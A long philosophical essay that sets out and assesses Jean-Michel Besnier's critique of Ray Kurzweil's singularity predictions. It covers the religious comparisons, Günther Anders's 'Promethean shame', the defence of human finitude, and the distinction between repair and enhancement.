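# Jean-Michel Besnier's critique of Ray Kurzweil's technological singularity

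## What Kurzweil predicts and who Besnier is

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that a technological singularity will arrive in about 2045, a period when people merge with machine intelligence and its power grows beyond present understanding. Singularitarianism is the belief that the singularity is coming and that people should welcome it and prepare for it. Jean-Michel Besnier, emeritus professor of philosophy at Sorbonne Université in Paris, has written against such hopes since 2009. He objects to the wish to be something other than human, which he finds in the idea of the singularity and in the wider movement around it, but he mostly doesn't dispute the forecasts.

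The word "singularity" predates Kurzweil. Krüger (2021), in *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, traces it to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, which a friend reported in 1958. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism: a machine that beats people at every intellectual task will also beat them at designing machines, so it can build a better one, which can do the same. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge later compared the singularity to a black hole, past whose edge nobody can see. In 1993 he told a NASA symposium to expect superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after.

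### Kurzweil's prediction

Kurzweil was an engineer long before he was a futurist. As a schoolboy he built a computer and programmed it to write piano music, and his later work on character recognition led to the flatbed scanner and the first reading machine for the blind, according to The New Republic's review *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*.

Kurzweil's argument starts from his "law of accelerating returns". Each advance in a technology gives engineers better tools for making the next, so progress compounds. In the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he extends this law to the whole history of the universe. In his account, chemistry made DNA possible, DNA produced brains, and brains built technology. The singularity begins in the fifth of his six epochs, when technology merges with the brains that made it. He claims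 that the rate at which basic technical approaches change doubles every decade, and that the power of information technology doubles about every year. He estimates that the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

Such figures come from repeated doubling. Something that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2ⁿ in *n* years, which is 1,024 after ten years and 1,048,576 after twenty. Half of the final amount arrives in the last year, so people who watch only the early part of the curve tend to miss what is coming. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake that has lily pads on less than 1 percent of its surface. The owner thinks it safe to go on holiday and returns to a lake full of pads, because seven more doublings have multiplied them by 128.

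The outcome depends heavily on the doubling time, which differs between the two books. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gives about sixteen months as the doubling time for computing power per dollar, and reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. These figures are consistent, since doubling every sixteen months for eighteen years gives a factor of roughly 11,600. Doubling every year would have given about 262,000. At the slower rate, computing power per dollar grows about 33,000-fold in twenty years and takes nearly twenty-seven years to grow a millionfold. The comparison is loose, because the yearly doubling of 2005 covered speed, capacity and bandwidth as well as price, and an 11,200-fold gain is still enormous. But Kurzweil did not move his date, and writes that "we have kept on schedule".

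Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that nobody can tell it from a person. He takes this as evidence of a human command of language and common sense, and he has a bet on it with Mitch Kapor under stricter rules than usual. He expects people to begin connecting the upper layers of the neocortex, where the brain does its abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. By 2045, he predicts, this will have extended their minds "many millions-fold".

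Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity is less certain than it looks. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation and finds that it seems to rest largely on an extrapolation of hardware trends and a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. The extrapolation is based on data, but the guess could be far off and no one could show that in advance.

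Kurzweil also expects biotechnology, and then robots the size of blood cells, to reverse ageing, so that people can live as long as they want. He distinguishes this from living forever. In the 2024 book he uses "longevity escape velocity" to mean the point at which medicine adds more than a year of life for every year that passes. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, quotes one of his headings, in which he promises this to "diligent people" by around 2030. She doubts it, pointing out that ageing involves interactions between genes, environment and the body's own regulation as well as molecular damage, and that undoing all this may be much harder than Kurzweil assumes.

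Kurzweil does not think any of this means the end of humanity. He foresees "a world that is still human but that transcends our biological roots". He defines humans as the species that tries to reach past its current limits, so by his definition a person who replaces most of their brain with faster hardware is doing the most human thing possible. He also warns in both books that the same technologies will amplify people's power to destroy, and in 2024 he writes that failure would put human survival in question.

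### Besnier's career and books

Besnier is a philosopher who taught at the technological university of Compiègne from 1988 to 2001, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Jean-Michel Besnier*. For about twenty years he belonged to CREA, a joint laboratory for applied epistemology of the École polytechnique and the CNRS, France's national research organisation. From July 2009 to April 2011 he was scientific director for science and society at the research directorate of the French ministry of higher education. He has also directed a CNRS research group on connected health and the augmented human.

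*Jean-Michel Besnier*, from the Paris music research institute IRCAM, describes his subject as the effect of science and technology on "representations and imaginations". He limits his claims accordingly. In *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*, a lecture at the Institut Diderot in Paris, Besnier (2023) tells his audience at the outset that he will not make forecasts and will speak about the fantasies and speculations that new technologies provoke. Data on chip prices therefore do little to confirm or refute him, and most of his objections would stand even if Kurzweil were right about 2029 and 2045. Besnier also gives little reason to think those dates are wrong.

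Besnier made this his subject with *Demain les posthumains* ("Tomorrow the Posthumans"), subtitled "Does the future still need us?". Hachette Littératures first published it in 2009. Many lists give a later year because they cite a later printing. Besnier (2010) is the Fayard edition, and Besnier (2012) is the Pluriel paperback.

According to the summary in the library record for the paperback, Besnier asks whether humans will soon give way to creatures they have made, part machine and part organism. Descartes hoped that knowledge would make people masters and possessors of nature. Besnier sees talk of posthumans as a break with that hope, because it describes a world of unpredictable, random emergence in which human initiative no longer matters much. He then sets out to define a "posthumanist" ethics, free of the myths of classical humanism, that today's world might need.

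That last step is surprising from an author who in 2023 calls the posthumanist future undesirable. He may have become more opposed to it over the years. The two positions may also be compatible, since one can want rules for living among robots and cyborgs without wanting them to replace anybody.

*Humanity: a Failed Experiment?*, Besnier's article for the French journal Futuribles, is about transhumanism, the movement to extend human capacities and lifespan through technology. He traces its prehistory from the hermetic writings of antiquity and Christian gnosis to scientists such as Einstein who mixed physics with metaphysics. He puts most weight on the American counterculture of the 1960s. Its members opposed a materialistic society, yet they prepared the ground for an ideology that would change society through technology, and so for a new materialism.

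Besnier finds the resulting doctrine vague and at times contradictory. He thinks its adherents care little for ethics or sociology and want technology to make up for human failings before the species comes to a bad end. He concluded that the movement would not get far without solid social and political arguments, but by 2023 he was less sure. In the lecture, he said he feared that posthumanism does have a future, and he pointed to Google's ageing-research company, Calico, and Elon Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink.

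His other books on the theme include *L'Homme simplifié* (2012), about people who adapt themselves to machines, as callers do when a telephone menu tells them to press the star key. His main later texts are a 2016 debate book with the entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre, a 2019 paper on birth, the 2023 lecture and several press interviews.

### Transhumanism and posthumanism

Besnier distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism by their prefixes. "Trans" suggests a transition, so transhumanism covers any project to augment people. "Post" suggests what comes afterwards, once augmentation has turned people into something no longer human. In the lecture, Besnier uses posthumanism to mean either the expectation of a world where humans have disappeared, because they have become cyborgs or a new species, or a set of values meant to replace humanism.

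Besnier met the word in its moral sense in 1999, when the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk argued that humanism grew out of books and letters and could not survive their loss of influence in a digital age. By Besnier's account, Jürgen Habermas objected that people would then soon have to accept clones and other artefacts as humans. Habermas held that a being programmed by someone else could hardly acquire the autonomy by which humans define themselves.

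Besnier argues that the line between the two movements, already thin in practice, does not hold. Transhumanists hope to remove suffering, illness, ageing, death and the role of chance in birth. Few people would defend any one of these, but Besnier says that removing them all would remove the human, so augmentation pursued to its end would become replacement.

The argument works only if those burdens are part of what "human" means, which Kurzweil denies. Besnier defines people by their limits, while Kurzweil defines them by their habit of passing those limits, and no experiment will settle which definition is right. In the discussion after the lecture, the journalist Ariel Kyrou, no supporter of transhumanism, said that transhumanists want to fuse only with machines that humans have built, so they never really leave the human behind. This favours Kurzweil's definition. Besnier responded to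 Kyrou's other remarks, which were about ecologists, but not to this one.

The technical premise of both movements is the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). In a foreword to Besnier's lecture, the philosopher André Comte-Sponville argues that today's posthumanism owes less to Nietzsche's call for a superman than to rapid progress in science and technology. Following Besnier, he says these four fields may converge.

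Besnier is interested in the techniques that transhumanists draw from the converging fields: artificial wombs, gene repair, tiny robots that seek out tumours, drugs that act on the brain's signalling chemicals, and the copying of a mind onto silicon. He is less concerned with whether each will work than with their joint effect on the imagination, which is that people stop asking what a human being is and start asking what they want to make of one.

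### Two definitions of the singularity

In *AI, Transhumanism, Post-Humanity*, a 2019 interview with DirectIndustry e-magazine, Besnier distinguished "soft" transhumanists, who want science to give everyone a longer life, from "hard" ones, mostly American, who want to rebuild people with new genes and electronics. He said the hard transhumanists often believe we are close to a rupture they call the singularity, "the moment when AI becomes self-aware" and gains complete autonomy from humans. When the interviewer asked whether he thought this was likely, he talked about the prospects of genetic engineering and did not return to self-aware machines.

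By "the Singularity", Kurzweil means the merger of humans with AI, in which layers of artificial neurons in the cloud expand human brains. He writes that AI "will become an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor. His definition doesn't require a separate machine to become conscious, and AI that is independent of humans is close to the opposite of what he hopes for.

According to Krüger, Vinge had already listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arrive: through computers, computer networks that develop consciousness, links between people and computers, or biological improvement. Besnier's definition resembles the conscious network, while Kurzweil's resembles the link between people and computers.

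Besnier's version does have some basis in Kurzweil's writing. In the chapter at the Kurzweil Library, machines redesign themselves in a cycle that unaided people cannot follow, and the nonbiological part of human intelligence ends up far larger than the biological part. Krüger goes further than Besnier and classes Kurzweil as a posthumanist. He reserves "transhumanism" for those who want to upgrade people and "technological posthumanism" for those who expect artificial intelligence to carry on evolution in their place. This classification fits Kurzweil's forecast of where most intelligence will end up, but it fits much less well with his insistence that the machines will be us.

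The two men also disagree about whether the singularity is a rupture. Besnier defines it as one and contrasts it with progress, which is continuous. Kurzweil explicitly says that there is no rupture in mathematical terms, because the growth rates stay finite, and that the change looks abrupt only to people who have not enhanced themselves. Besnier could reply that continuous growth can still take people past a limit. That seems logically right to me, but it is a different argument from the one he makes.

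Besnier does not mention Kurzweil by name in the 2019 interview or in the text of the 2023 lecture. In the lecture he names other transhumanists, including Kevin Warwick, a British cyberneticist who would like brain-to-brain signals to replace language, and Anders Sandberg, who defends a freedom to reshape one's own body. Far more often, he writes of "the transhumanists" as a single group.

Some of Besnier's charges therefore fit Kurzweil badly. In the lecture, Besnier says that for transhumanists the singularity is already beyond human control. Kurzweil promised in 2005 that "we will gain power over our fates", and he ends the introduction to his 2024 book by urging readers to anticipate the transition so they can help make it safe. He also writes that the universe is destined to fill with intelligence, which can fairly be read as fatalism, but he expects people to end up with more control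 over their lives than they have ever had.

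## The singularity as a promise of salvation

Besnier thinks that people hope for the singularity much as believers hope for salvation. His most detailed argument for this, which starts from the topic of birth, is in *L'offensive transhumaniste contre la naissance* ("The Transhumanist Offensive against Birth"), a short paper dated May 2019. He returns to the theme in the 2023 lecture.

### Birth and fabrication

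Besnier opens the paper by following Aristotle in treating ethics as the question of how people can live well, alone and together. This question is wider than whether an innovation does more good than harm. He objects to treating a living person as a container of genes and organs for engineers to swap, and he wants people to speak of care rather than repair. He takes even transhumanists' exaggerated prophecies seriously because they affect which research the public will accept and, increasingly, which research governments choose.

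In Besnier's argument, birth is "la passivité en nous" (the passivity in us) because it happens without our consent. It shows how vulnerable we are, and Besnier traces our anxieties back to it. The philosopher Hans Jonas saw a newborn as fragile and in need of protection, but also as the source of every possibility. According to Besnier, transhumanists see only a sign of the finitude they want to end. He links this to Günther Anders's idea that people feel ashamed before the machines they have made.

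Their remedy is to replace birth with fabrication. Besnier already sees this aim in medically assisted reproduction, which corrects nature and opens the way to made-to-order children. The posthuman would be cloned and grown in an artificial womb according to a programme, without sexual reproduction. Chance would still play some part, through random mutations set off by synthetic biology rather than through the meeting of sperm and egg. Besnier sees the wish for immortality as the counterpart of this wish to replace birth. He says people who want immortality expect technology to make them immortal by killing the life in them, along with desire and sexuality.

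Besnier thinks the hostility to birth is old. Plato described the body as the soul's tomb, and the German idealists Fichte and Hegel tried to derive nature from mind. But people may only now have the tools to act on this hostility.

Besnier asks whether we should oppose assisted reproduction or go back to natural birth without ultrasound, and answers "certainement pas" (certainly not). For him, resistance means asserting what ought to be against what others present as inevitable. But he also counts assisted reproduction as part of the project he attacks, and his argument lacks a test for telling acceptable help from the "offensive" of his title.

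Besnier's argument about birth fits Kurzweil only loosely. In a heading in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil calls human cloning "The Least Interesting Application of Cloning Technology", and much of what he promises is for people who are already alive. Besnier's argument about the body fits him better. Kurzweil describes our "version 1.0 biological bodies" as "frail and subject to a myriad of failure modes", which is close to the complaint of the ancient sects with which Besnier compares transhumanists.

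### The Gnostic comparison

Gnosticism was a group of religious movements in the first Christian centuries that considered the created world botched and sought release through knowledge. In the lecture, Besnier says the Gnostics blamed a clumsy or malicious maker, the Demiurge. They hoped knowledge would prepare the way for a good divinity who would redo the Creation, so that people would no longer be born unfinished, sickly and mortal. He finds the same refusal to accept the human condition in the transhumanist wish to be rid of human limits. The 2019 paper adds that the Gnostics' rejection of the world went as far as hatred of the body.

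Besnier makes the comparison with Gnosticism tentatively. In 2019 he calls it a "hypothesis of reading", and in 2023 he says it would be worth digging into. Neither text quotes a Gnostic writing, or a transhumanist who cites one. He names Raymond Ruyer's 1974 book *La Gnose de Princeton* among the forerunners for the comparison, but it is weak support. Schovanec, in *Posthumanism*, finds it unclear whether Ruyer was describing a real Gnostic group, his own wishes or a fiction.

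Some of Kurzweil's language sounds Gnostic. The publicity text for his book *The Singularity Is Near* describes an era in which our species "breaks the shackles of its genetic legacy". In *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, the theologian Michael DeLashmutt (2006) quotes Kurzweil on "the freeing of the human mind from its severe physical limitations" as the next step in evolution. DeLashmutt calls this vision "Manichean", after an ancient religion that set spirit against matter. The role Kurzweil gives knowledge also fits Gnosticism. In the press article *Promise of rapture for high tech elite* (2011), the interviewee Lindvall sums up Gnosticism as the idea that people "save themselves by being smart", and adds that Gnostics looked down on ordinary Christians.

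Unlike the Gnostics, who wanted to escape the world, Kurzweil wants intelligence to spread through the universe and expects that it will. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, and he neither blames a maker nor seems to think the universe is a mistake.

Besnier's comparison of transhumanists with Gnostics has a further difficulty. He observes that transhumanists who want to shed the body also discard inner life, and treat people as mechanisms that respond to stimuli, as the psychologist B. F. Skinner did. Gnostics despised the body because they believed it imprisoned something divine. If transhumanists think there is nothing inside to set free, they no longer have that reason for despising it. Kurzweil fits the comparison better than the people Besnier has in mind. He calls himself a "patternist" and takes patterns of information to be the fundamental reality. In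 his view, the particles in his brain and body change within weeks, but the pattern they make continues. Someone who believes this could easily come to think of the body as a container.

### Rupture and progress

In the lecture, Besnier speaks of demanding "la Singularité comme le Salut" (the Singularity as Salvation). He argues that people who do this are waiting for a mutation, such as the arrival of a self-aware artificial intelligence, rather than working for progress. A mutation is the opposite of progress because it requires a rupture, while progress is continuous. He concludes that transhumanists are not heirs of the Enlightenment, although claiming that they are sometimes helps win acceptance for their ideas.

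Besnier's examples show that he understands rupture broadly. Alfred Korzybski, whose "general semantics" had some influence on the American counterculture, wanted a language without the verb "to be", so that speakers would stop dividing the world into fixed substances. The writer Jean-Michel Truong draws on the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin to describe an evolution in which consciousness gradually frees itself from the body.

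Besnier is more generous to transhumanists in the 2019 paper. He says they follow modern ideals as much as Gnostic ones, because they refuse to let nature or fate determine their lives. But he cites Condorcet, the Enlightenment philosopher of progress, to argue that modernity kept people in continuity with nature. Transhumanists and Gnostics, he says, both want to break with it.

The two texts can be reconciled, since transhumanists may have inherited the modern aim of autonomy while abandoning the modern way of pursuing it. But the lecture doesn't mention this shared aim, and its flat denial goes further than the 2019 argument supports. The meaning of continuity also changes, from a link between people and nature in 2019 to a link between successive stages of progress in 2023.

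Condorcet is in any case an awkward source for Besnier to cite. He thought that human life might lengthen without any assignable limit, but he denied that people would become immortal. Kurzweil makes nearly the same distinction between living as long as we want and living forever. The transhumanists Nick Bostrom and James Hughes count Condorcet among their forerunners, although Krüger objects that they lack concrete evidence for this ancestry.

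Krüger also draws on historians who have shown that many eighteenth-century British and American thinkers, including the chemist and minister Joseph Priestley, saw progress as a divine plan. These thinkers expected steady improvement in this world and full happiness at the end of time. So someone who hopes for salvation hasn't necessarily given up on progress.

Whether "rupture" fits Kurzweil's singularity depends on what is supposed to break. Kurzweil rightly says that the growth curve doesn't. If a quantity doubles once a year, 2ᵗ⁺ˢ = 2ˢ × 2ᵗ, so moving its curve *s* years along has the same effect as stretching it vertically, and no point on it is special. The "knee of the curve", where growth seems to take off, shifts when the scale of the graph changes. Kurzweil partly admits this when he defines the knee as the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable. He also finds "double" exponential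 growth in some of his data, where the growth rate itself keeps growing, but that curve is smooth too.

Even so, Kurzweil likes to describe the singularity as a rupture. On the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls it "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". He also heads a section of his first chapter with the writer Michael Anissimov's prediction that a self-improving intelligence will probably bring "a fundamental discontinuity".

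Besnier could still call the result a rupture, because Kurzweil expects no distinction between human and machine after the singularity. Anyone who rejects Kurzweil's definition of humans may reasonably call that a break. But this defence undermines Besnier's conclusion about the Enlightenment. If small, continuous steps can produce a rupture, then rupture is not the opposite of progress, and someone who wants one can still be an heir of the Enlightenment. Kurzweil seems to be an heir who has taken its faith in progress to an extreme.

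### Giving up mastery

Near the end of the lecture, Besnier takes up the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's idea that today's engineers have given up Descartes's principle of mastery for a "principe d'immaîtrise", a principle of non-mastery. In Dupuy's view, they want their creations to surprise them. Unlike the sorcerer's apprentice in the story, who was merely incompetent, they take on the role by vocation. Besnier fears that this principle serves as an alibi for a "religiosité molle", a soft religiosity, which legitimizes a loss of confidence in human beings.

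In the discussion that followed, the literary scholar Claude Habib connected this with ChatGPT. Habib said that engineers accept not knowing what goes on inside the algorithm, while people reduce human beings to stimulus and response. The mystery that people once found in themselves has moved to the machine. The observation is good, but tolerating surprises is different from seeking them, and Besnier offers no evidence about what engineers want.

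Kurzweil certainly opposes non-mastery. He writes that for every quandary there is an idea that will let us prevail, and that we can find it. His whole project assumes that people can read and then revise the "source code" of their own intelligence, which extends Descartes's ambition of mastery to the mind.

The charge also seems to clash with the one about birth, where Besnier accuses transhumanists of wanting to control everything, but the contradiction may be the transhumanists' own. In *Aspirations métaphysiques et attentes eschatologiques chez les transhumanistes*, the sociologist Cécilia Calheiros (2019) similarly found in their writings strong individualism and a heightened wish for control, together with a longing to merge with something greater and lose oneself in it. She sees that longing most clearly in the hope that uploaded minds will join in a single global consciousness. Most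 transhumanists, she says, prefer a future in which people keep their bodies and add machinery to them.

### Kurzweil's answer

In an e-mail quoted in *Promise of rapture for high tech elite*, Kurzweil called the comparison with religion "incorrect" because religions "emerged in pre-scientific times" and rest on faith.

Kurzweil's 2005 book gives an account of the idea's origin that supports him. As an inventor in the 1970s, he noticed that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he began to model technological trends to time his own. The modelling later became a pursuit in its own right, and by his account he arrived at the singularity by following the trends further.

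Kurzweil's denial seems rather narrow in light of the same pages, since he denies taking the singularity on faith but is quite willing to be reverent about it. His parents, who had fled the Holocaust, wanted a less provincial religious upbringing for him and sent him to a Unitarian church, where the children studied a different religion every six months. His grandfather once handled manuscripts by Leonardo da Vinci and spoke of it as if he had touched the work of God. Kurzweil says that this was the religion he grew up with, "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". He describes his discovery of the singularity as "a progressive awakening" and says that truly understanding it changes one's view of one's own life. Calheiros also quotes him as calling the singularity an essentially spiritual undertaking that moves towards the divine.

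### What scholars of religion have found

The phrase "secularised eschatology" describes Besnier's reading well. Eschatology is the doctrine of the end of the present world and the salvation that follows, and in this reading technology takes the role of God. In the lecture, Besnier calls the posthuman the "eschatological" beyond of the human, but the fuller phrase, "techno-eschatologie sécularisée", is Calheiros's.

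Calheiros works from manifestos, a list of frequently asked questions, essays on a French transhumanist website and books, including Kurzweil's. She describes no interviews, so her evidence is mainly about what committed transhumanists publish. She interprets it using the sociologist Georg Simmel's concept of "religiosity", a trusting relation to something higher. A person can have that relation to God, art, a country or science, and it can exist without religion. Calheiros finds this trust in transhumanism but declines to call the movement a religion because, she says, transhumanists don't agree that they belong to one and don't draw on the spiritual content of other religions.

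Her second reason is hard to reconcile with her own evidence, because she also argues that Teilhard de Chardin shaped their imagination. Teilhard thought evolution was heading for an "Omega Point", where humanity would reach a divine state. Calheiros points out that Kurzweil also divides history into stages that end with a cosmic awakening, and that he cites two physicists who had drawn on Teilhard. Krüger sees the same parallel and notes that Kurzweil doesn't say where his stages come from. This makes an indirect influence plausible, but nobody has shown that Kurzweil took the scheme from Teilhard.

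DeLashmutt, who wants a Christian theology of technology, argues that Kurzweil treats information technology as the means of saving both the individual and the cosmos. He also stresses how this differs from Christianity, since Kurzweil relies on engineers to bring about the end of history, which Christians leave to God. A longer life only postpones death, whereas Christians believe that Christ has defeated death and that the believer passes through it to eternal life. Krüger adds that Christian salvation depends on a judgement of how people have lived, while the prophets of the singularity offer immortality to everyone alive.

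Transhumanists mostly see themselves as secular. In a 2005 survey reported in *H+ and Religion* (Hughes, 2007), one of the ten statements they most agreed with was that human progress will come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. This counts against any claim that they are believers without knowing it, but it is compatible with a secularised eschatology, which keeps the hope of salvation without the belief in God.

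Scholars have likened the singularity to several different religions, which is a reason for caution about these comparisons. Schovanec compares Kurzweil with Judaism and reports that Besnier had earlier looked to "Eastern" traditions such as Buddhism. If Gnostics, Buddhists, Jews and a Jesuit all match well, the likeness probably lies in something that many religions share, such as the hope that death is not the end, and is therefore weak evidence that transhumanism descends from any one of them. Schovanec remarks that there are as many definitions of religion as authors, and that arguments over whether something is religious are rarely conclusive.

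### Whether a religious shape counts against the prediction

A belief with religious origins can still be true. The accuracy of Kurzweil's figures for computing power does not depend on his hopes, and he gives dates that can turn out to be wrong. In the blog post *Technological singularity as religious* (2011), a religious transhumanist goes further and objects to the common assumption that being religious is a weakness in an idea.

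The resemblance does give us a reason to put less trust in other people's belief in the singularity. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* who has discussed the idea at length with Kurzweil, says in *Promise of rapture for high tech elite* that it offers non-religious people the same comfort as heaven. People accept comforting ideas without much evidence, so the popularity of this one is only a weak reason to think it is true.

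The same suspicion can apply to Kurzweil himself. DeLashmutt accuses him of arguing that our technology must be able to overcome death because we need it to, which would be a very bad argument. But DeLashmutt also says that Kurzweil bases his forecasts on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and this is an argument from data. Wishful thinking is more likely to have influenced Kurzweil where he lacks data, as in his guess at how much machine computation it would take to transform society.

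Besnier uses the comparison to argue that people who ask for the singularity are asking for an end to the human condition. His use of it doesn't depend on any of the points above.

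## Weariness of being oneself and the defence of finitude

Besnier attributes the wish to end the human condition to people's discouragement about being human. In the 2023 lecture, he takes this diagnosis from the German philosopher Günther Anders and the French sociologist Alain Ehrenberg, and responds by defending human limits.

### Promethean shame

In *L'obsolescence de l'homme*, Anders (1956) reproduces a diary he kept in California in March 1942. He visited an exhibition of new technology with a companion he calls T. When one of the most complex machines started up, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed that they were such clumsy tools beside the machines. Anders named this "Promethean shame", the shame people feel at the humiliatingly high quality of things they have made themselves.

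Anders thought T. was most deeply ashamed of having been born rather than made. Engineers had calculated every detail of the machine, while T. owed his existence to blind procreation. The self-made man of the nineteenth century had been too proud to owe himself to anyone else, but T. would have been glad to be a product, whoever had made him.

Anders rejects the objection that people ought to be proud of machines because people build them. He replies that 99 percent of us have built none of them and meet them as strange objects, often ones we can't afford. He answers the objection that nobody has seen this shame by saying that ashamed people hide it, so an observer usually has to infer it from behaviour. That makes the idea hard to test. T. may just have been awed or bored, and Anders doesn't report what T. said when he started talking again.

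Anders's better evidence is a US air force instructor who taught recruits that the human being is a "faulty construction" for the tasks ahead. In the German original, Anders explains that the instructor had reversed the usual view of people as adaptable and things as rigid. Engineers can redesign a machine every day, but the human body has hardly changed since people lived in caves. So experimenters put volunteers into cold chambers, low-pressure cabins and centrifuges to find out how far they could push the body to meet the machine's requirements.

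Besnier changes the idea slightly. He calls it the Promethean shame "d'être soi" (of being oneself) and says it consists in noticing that we can no longer control the objects we produce. But being outclassed by an object is different from losing control of it. A pocket calculator, for example, outclasses nearly everyone at arithmetic, yet its owner controls it completely.

Besnier's account of a transhumanist meeting in Paris shows the attitude more clearly than T.'s silence does. An American speaker, who Besnier thinks was James Hughes, argued that people should become more like machines and conform to what their machines expect. A woman protested that we are not robots, because we have consciousness. The speaker threw up his arms and said "hélas !" (alas), then added that consciousness had become obsolete and even a hindrance.

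Kurzweil doesn't talk like this. With his reverence for human creativity, he is closer to the proud Prometheus whom Anders thought was dying out.

### Ehrenberg's thesis about depression

Besnier connects this shame with Ehrenberg's 1998 book *La Fatigue d'être soi*, whose title means "weariness of being oneself". According to the publisher Odile Jacob, Ehrenberg studied the history of psychiatry and changing ways of life to find out why depression had become so widespread. He tentatively concluded that depression is inherent in a society whose norm now rests on responsibility and personal initiative rather than guilt and discipline. Haxaire quotes him as saying that the individual now faces "a pathology of inadequacy".

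In Freud's model, people fell ill from the conflict between their impulses and what society demanded of them. In Ehrenberg's, society expects people to become themselves, and the depressed person can't find the energy for it. *Weariness of the self*, a review in the journal *ephemera*, describes a self that suffers from its own sovereignty and endless opportunities.

Besnier adds machines to this hypothesis, which has nothing to do with them by itself. He says that humanity has entered a phase of self-depreciation "face au monde qu'elle engendre" (faced with the world it creates), and he describes a generalised depression, perhaps combined with hyperactivity as a way of escaping the emptiness. This requires Anders's premise that people measure themselves against machines, since someone can easily be worn out by the expectations of parents, employers and themselves without ever making that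 comparison.

Applying the thesis to all of humanity also makes an existing problem worse. In *Autonomy*, a review of a later book by Ehrenberg, the sociologist Castel (2010) objects that Ehrenberg seems to treat autonomy as independent of the social conditions that make it possible. A person's income and job affect how heavy the demand for initiative is, and a claim about humanity as a whole leaves out these differences.

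In the discussion after the lecture, Besnier was more cautious. When a listener asked whether young people were condemned to depression, he said he would rather call them disillusioned and cynical, and mentioned young people in China who refuse salaried work. He also doubted that machines could fascinate people for long, and if he is right, the shame may be temporary.

### The distress of being unique

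Besnier thinks the "malaise de la singularité", a second condition described by Anders, reinforces the weariness. It is the distress of being unique, impossible to duplicate and therefore bound to die.

Anders had noticed that mass-produced goods have a kind of immortality. When a light bulb burns out, an identical one replaces it and in a sense continues its life. When the Nazis burned books in 1933, they destroyed only copies, whereas the fire at the library of Alexandria destroyed pages that existed nowhere else. A person is like one of those pages because no identical copy exists to replace them.

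Anders saw what this can do to someone when he visited a dying man in a Californian hospital. The man asked whether the doctors could "preserve" people, like fruit. When Anders said no, the man complained that they had no "spare men" either, though there were spares for everything else. His last words were "Isn't it a shame?" Besnier uses the story to explain that posthumanism offers people a way to lose a vulnerability they find harder and harder to bear.

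But a replacement would not have saved the dying man. Anders points out that my replacement can say "I am I" just as I do, but he will be talking about himself. The dying man regarded being irreplaceable as a defect, though humanists had always prized it.

In this phrase "singularité" means the uniqueness of an individual. Anders's German word is "Einzigkeit", so the match with Kurzweil's term is an accident of translation, and Besnier doesn't remark on it in the lecture. The match is still apt, because if the technological singularity allowed people to copy minds, as believers in uploading hope, nobody would have to be singular in Anders's sense.

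Anders's objection would still apply, since an uploaded copy of the dying man looks very much like a spare man. Kurzweil's view of a person as a continuing pattern gives him a good answer when the pattern changes gradually in one body, but it helps him less if the copy wakes up while the original is still alive.

Anders also doubted that people want immortality. He thought that we don't want to die, but that we don't positively want to live for millions of years either, since we can't even imagine it. Kurzweil's aim of living as long as we want is compatible with this, because someone could prefer every day not to die the next without ever wanting to live forever.

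### Accepting finitude

Besnier counts birth, suffering, ageing and death as part of being human, so he says that rejecting posthumanism would require people to reconcile themselves to a "conception finitiste de l'humain", a view of human beings as finite. They would also have to value vulnerability again and fight the division of humanity into the well-off and the "chimpanzees of the future", Laurent Alexandre's phrase for people who don't keep up with artificial intelligence.

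The worry about division is serious, but it is about equality and doesn't depend on finitude. Besnier cites Habermas's term "liberal eugenics" for a market in which biotechnologies are consumer goods and the richest buy improvements for themselves. The argument would be much weaker if the treatments became cheap, and the rich can already buy better health care in a world where everyone ages and dies.

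Besnier says little in the lecture about why vulnerability is worth having. One possible reason is that people who can be hurt need each other's care, which he had defended against mere repair in 2019. But a good nurse can value care and still be pleased when a patient no longer needs it, so valuing care doesn't require valuing illness.

In his foreword to the lecture, André Comte-Sponville defends a "humanism of finitude", drawing on Montaigne, who thought it impossible and monstrous to want a handful bigger than the fist. Comte-Sponville admits that it is becoming increasingly possible. He says it is for us to decide whether it is monstrous, individually through morality and together through politics and law. This seems a better defence than Besnier's because it doesn't rely on a definition of the human to settle what people should do.

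Anders, whose diagnosis Besnier borrows, rejected any defence of human nature as such. He wrote that he didn't consider existing species good merely because they exist, and that nature itself readily produces mutations. He objected to altering the body because people were modelling themselves on their instruments and so giving up their freedom. By that standard, a pilot remade to suit a cockpit has lost something important, while a woman who slows her ageing to see her great-grandchildren grow up may not have lost anything.

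### Repair and enhancement

Accepting finitude does not mean refusing medicine, so Besnier needs to distinguish the two. Michel Hannoun, a doctor and former member of parliament, pressed him on this after the lecture. Hannoun said that his hip prosthesis, glasses, implants and stents already made him feel like an augmented man, but that he was not a transhumanist.

Besnier replied that Hannoun had been repaired rather than enhanced. His devices restored a native capacity and let him go on living by the norms of the species. An enhanced person would gain new faculties, such as sensitivity to electric waves through shark genes or echolocation through bat genes. Besnier also counts drugs that keep people awake for days as enhancement. He hesitates over the pacemaker, which could at a stretch count because it works autonomously, but notes that it only maintains a mechanism already there.

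The line between repair and enhancement holds for many cases, provided it is drawn between uses rather than technologies. The same drug might be a repair for a patient who can't stay awake and an enhancement for a soldier who doesn't want to sleep. Other cases are harder to classify. If a blind person received bat genes and could find their way by echolocation, the faculty would be new to the species but would make up for lost sight.

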